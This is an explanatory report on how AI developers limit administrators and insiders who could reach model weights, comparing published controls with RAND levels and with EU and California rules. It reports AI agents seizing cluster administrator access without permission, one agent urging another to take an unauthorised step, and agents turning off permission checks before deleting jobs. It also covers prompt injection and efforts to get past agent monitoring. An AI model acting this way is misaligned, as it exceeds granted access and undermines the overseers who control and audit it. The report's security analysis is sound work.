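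RAND also proposes limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, regardless of who requests it. In one of its examples, a server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND warns that a thief might need only part of the weights, or a less precise version, and advises developers to assume that the useful amount is at least ten times smaller. Even a tenth of a terabyte would take more than 28 years. This defence works only because weights are so large, and a small file like the Top Secret report in the earlier examples would pass through almost at once. Some of the experts thought the limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and seriously disruptive.

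### AI agents with administrators' credentials

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. If a developer gives an agent credentials for restarting jobs or changing machine images, the agent becomes a cluster administrator. Agents can also gain the role without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in an internal security evaluation gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July 2026. OpenAI then reduced accounts' permanent privileges, among other changes described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

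In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under somebody else's control. His reasoning does not assume that models are malicious, and it is close to Gligor's reason for restricting administrators.

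Nadella's proposals also resemble the older rules. He wants the controls on a model's access to sit outside the model, and he traces this to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Every meaningful action should leave a record that the model cannot alter. No single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence needed to judge it, which is the separation between administrator and auditor that the Orange Book left out. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that in Sydney in November, Nadella added that each agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. This would make automated actions easier to trace than when many programs share an account.

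Narrow roles may suit AI agents better than they suit people. A company can give an agent an account for a single task and delete it an hour later, which would be tiresome for a human engineer. The limits also work the same way whether an agent is mistaken, misled or pursuing a goal of its own.

Other safeguards against insiders depend on the insider being human. A company cannot check an agent's employment history or deter it with the prospect of prison. It also cannot assume that two agents are independent, since they may be copies of the same model with the same faults. The 1% calculation above would be badly wrong for a team of identical agents. OpenAI found that in the July incident, agents took on goals from one another, and when one hesitated over an unauthorised step, another told it to go ahead. A second agent's approval may therefore be a much weaker safeguard than a second person's.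 Nadella recommends using a variety of models, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another.

Agents also bring back the Trojan horse in a new form. An attacker can hide instructions in the text an agent reads for its work, so reading a document can be almost as dangerous for an agent as running a program. An equivalent of the XTS-400's integrity levels would stop an agent with administrator credentials from reading web pages, customers' messages and code from outside the company. That would be safer, but an agent that cannot read a customer's fault report will not be much use for fixing the fault. The draft standard for level 5 would screen outside data before it reaches models, though *Security Architecture Overview* says that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The standard would also keep experiments run by AI models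 outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

An agent can also undo the separation between the people around it. Suppose the platform engineers in the twelve-person example give an agent their powers and let the four operators send it requests. An operator who can get the agent to alter a machine no longer needs to be a platform engineer to do so, and the number of people who can reach the weights on their own may rise from six to ten. Requiring a second approver helps only if the developer carefully defines who counts as a second party. If an engineer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, the system may record two approvals when only one person was involved, so the rule should count an agent and whoever instructs it as one party.

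## What do AI developers say they do to limit administrators?

AI developers generally publish more about testing their models than about limiting the people who run their clusters. Anthropic gives the most specific account of its controls on staff. It also defines a group of insiders it does not expect those controls to stop, which probably includes most of its cluster administrators.

### Anthropic's controls on access to weights

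Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. It reported at the time that any employee who needed access to model weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's approval, and that the permission expired automatically. The company wanted to reduce the chance that one compromised account would expose the weights, so the rule guards against stolen credentials as well as dishonest staff.

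The second party approves the request but does not necessarily watch how the access is used. An engineer with a genuine reason to use the weights could get approval and then try to copy them before the permission expires. Limits on outgoing data are more useful against this, but Anthropic described its limits as preliminary in 2025.

Anthropic has been less clear about standing access, which people or programs hold all the time without having to request it. Anthropic (2026) lists an October 2024 plan to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports "reducing" the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The later statement covers more kinds of system, so Anthropic may have met its original goal for the weights.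 But it gives no numbers, and the NSA's experience after Snowden shows that a reported cut means little without a reliable starting figure.

As part of the same effort, Anthropic also set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and began recording more of what happens on individual machines. The added logging matters most for platform engineers, who can act without being recorded in the cluster's own log.

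Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on weight security, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog. The controls include two-party approval, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, the two-party rule has an exception for emergencies. In 2025 the company had listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its future work.

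Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This would cover much of the work that Gligor assigned to the auditor. How well this limits administrators will depend on who controls the records and the AI that searches them.

### The insiders outside the scope

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, divided insiders into two groups by their access to systems that process model weights. "Basic" insiders have no permanent or time-limited access, while "sophisticated" insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. The ASL-3 security standard covers threats from basic insiders but not sophisticated ones.

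The labels are misleading because the definitions depend on access rather than skill. An administrator who doesn't know how to avoid detection counts as sophisticated if the job includes root access to a machine that runs the model. In the twelve-person example, the identity managers and platform engineers would be out of scope, and the operators probably would be too. Anthropic's two-party rule still applies to these people, but the company does not claim that its safeguards would stop them.

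Before that version, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change. At this level, the company was mainly concerned that many people might get an unguarded model and use it to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk.

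This is a reasonable argument about how likely a theft is, but a weaker one about how much harm it would do. The harm depends on whether the thief keeps the weights, which adds one dangerous user, or publishes them, which gives everybody an unguarded copy. Anthropic was originally concerned about the second outcome.

Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August 2026. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, met the higher standard, but it thinks developers will eventually need to. For AI systems that can automate the work of top research teams, its 2026 policy recommends that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers would probably need to restrict or monitor everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff.

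That is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone, because a careful developer that paused would let less careful ones set the pace of development. But it considers it plausible that its systems will reach this level of capability as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little work on the matching physical security.

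### Other developers

OpenAI described a similar approval system in its 2024 account of securing its research infrastructure. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires unless renewed. OpenAI cut accounts' permanent privileges after the July 2026 incident, so some standing access seems to have remained, as at Anthropic. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for access based on people's jobs and need to know, but does not define which insiders its controls should stop.

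The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. It recommends level 3 for models that can greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that can automate it. The first version, from 2024, said that at its higher security levels the company would change its tools so that nobody could access the model weights alone. A RAND level is a broader target, but outsiders learn less from it about what Google's administrators can do today.

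Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) lists insiders among the threats that its protections for high-risk models should stop. It would limit access to the weights of the most capable models mainly to core researchers and to safety and security teams. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) refers to preventing theft by a "motivated non-state actor". An administrator acting alone might fit that description, but the phrase more naturally suggests an outside criminal group.

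### How do the published controls compare with RAND's levels?

RAND's level 3, which should stop insiders, is the most useful standard for judging limits on administrators. Anthropic does not claim to meet it. Its published controls are similar to RAND's in some respects, but less strict.

| Subject | RAND's level 3 | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | Nobody has it | Fewer accounts have it |
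| Approval | Several people, including a senior executive, approve a full copy of the weights | A second party approves each request for access |
| Changes to sensitive code | At least two people approve every update | Some changes need additional reviews, and Claude helps with routine ones |
| Logs | People can add records but not edit them | The company keeps central logs and analyses them automatically |
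| Insiders | The controls should stop them | The standard leaves out those who have or can request access to systems that process weights |

The practical difference may be smaller than it appears in the table. Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls for ASL-3 but describes only some of them, so it could have undisclosed logs that nobody can edit. The difference in the last row is harder to explain by undisclosed controls, because the company chose that limit and published it.

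Neither RAND's 2026 report on developers' techniques nor the draft standard for level 5 makes level 3 easier to meet. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with level 4 once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate research.

### Duties under European and Californian rules

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. They therefore have to consider the insiders whom Anthropic excluded from ASL-3, although the code does not divide insiders by their access the way Anthropic did.

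The code suggests four measures under the heading of insider threats:

- background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, or who could reach the systems that manage access to them;
- training to help staff recognise and report insider threats;
- isolation to prevent models from copying themselves out;
- checks for tampering with training data.

The first measure sensibly covers identity managers, but the list omits a two-person rule and an independent auditor. It relies mainly on vetting, which the armed forces also relied on before the Orange Book and which did not stop Snowden.

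California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum standard, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak controls, but the state can seek a penalty if the developer does not do what it has published. Developers must report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed treating the theft itself as such an incident. That would be much more useful for learning about insiders, because the harm from stolen weights may come months later or be impossible to trace.

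### Insider cases at AI companies

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who was not an administrator. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to a personal cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The 2024 indictment describes how he copied material into a notes application on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

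A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August, a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge acquitted him of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The conviction for trade-secret theft stands, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

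The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If so, the controls around those documents look rather weak, since the thief kept copying them for almost a year.

Separate administrator roles would not have stopped Ding, because he took documents and did not need an administrator's powers. Most of the protections that developers have built around weights would not have stopped him either. At about 3 kilobytes of plain text a page, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes, which could be transferred in 15 hours even under RAND's strict example of a limit, 400 kilobytes an hour. Narrower access to documents, or closer monitoring of uploads to personal accounts, would have been more relevant.

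In an April 2026 case at Anthropic, contractors at companies that label training data used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. The contractors were not administrators. The key worked for models including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached any model weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access to its human feedback platforms.

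The other case, which rud.is also describes, seems to have been an accident. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this, because it was not recording the employee's use of AI. The company discovered the agents only because of the damage.

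This resembles a weakness in the Orange Book, which let administrators choose whose actions to record. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. The company acknowledged in its August risk report that monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. By the end of that month, it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

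There seems to be no public record of a cluster administrator stealing a model's weights. But companies have little reason to announce such a theft, and a careful administrator might leave no sign of one.

### Who checks the controls?

In 2026, no government body appears to examine AI developers' administrator roles the way evaluators examined those of B2 and B3 systems, with access to the design and source code. Existing independent checks cover only parts of the problem.

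Certification audits are the most routine check. Anthropic's certifications include ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests over a period of months whether a company's controls worked as described. These audits should catch a company that says it removes former employees' access but does not. They are less useful for checking whether a platform engineer could bypass the two-party rule, because a company largely decides which controls to describe.

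Outside specialists have also examined the ASL-3 controls themselves. Anthropic says third-party audits of its initial design produced important suggestions, and it hires testers to simulate attacks. This is closer to what the Orange Book's evaluators did, but Anthropic chooses and pays these specialists and has published little of what they found.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has had unusually good access to Anthropic's evidence. For its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists answers to more than two dozen questions among its evidence. A METR researcher also spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some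 of which the company has fixed.

But these reviews mainly concern AI systems. Anthropic limited its sabotage report to harm caused largely by a model's own actions and excluded deliberate harm by people. A favourable review of that report therefore gives little evidence of protection against a human administrator who wants to steal the model.

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires an outside review of a whole risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of its management, can also request one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether those procedures work. Otherwise, the chief executive and a senior official responsible for the policy decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately.

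This last arrangement differs from the Orange Book system even more than the lack of source-code review does. The Department of Defense separated the vendor, the evaluators and the official who approved each installation. An AI developer sets up and runs its own cluster, and itself decides whether the cluster is safe enough.

### Why do companies withhold details?

Anthropic says it redacts its risk reports mainly because of legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Its security roadmap adds that disclosing too much about current protections would help attackers. According to rud.is, the company also withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where future models might learn about them.

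The concern about attackers is reasonable, and the US government also restricted details of flaws in rated products. Honeywell's customers could still read in the manual which roles could override the labels. A vendor has to give its customers that kind of information so they can run the system, whereas an AI developer's cluster has no outside buyers who need it.

Secrecy from the public is less useful against insiders, who may already know how the controls work. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees so that they can object if the public version is misleading. This allows some internal scrutiny, but a fairly large group also learns where the weaknesses are. Partly for this reason, Anthropic stopped giving the full version to all its regularly cleared staff in July 2026.

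IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies send information about insider threats to regulators in confidence and leave it out of public summaries. This resembles how the government handled flaws in rated products. The proposal would need a regulator with enough technical staff to question what a company submits.

Anthropic has committed to another option, embedding independent evaluators who would see more internal information than outside reviewers usually do. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support them, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence. The evaluators could test what a platform engineer can actually reach if the company lets them examine its administrators' access as well as its models.
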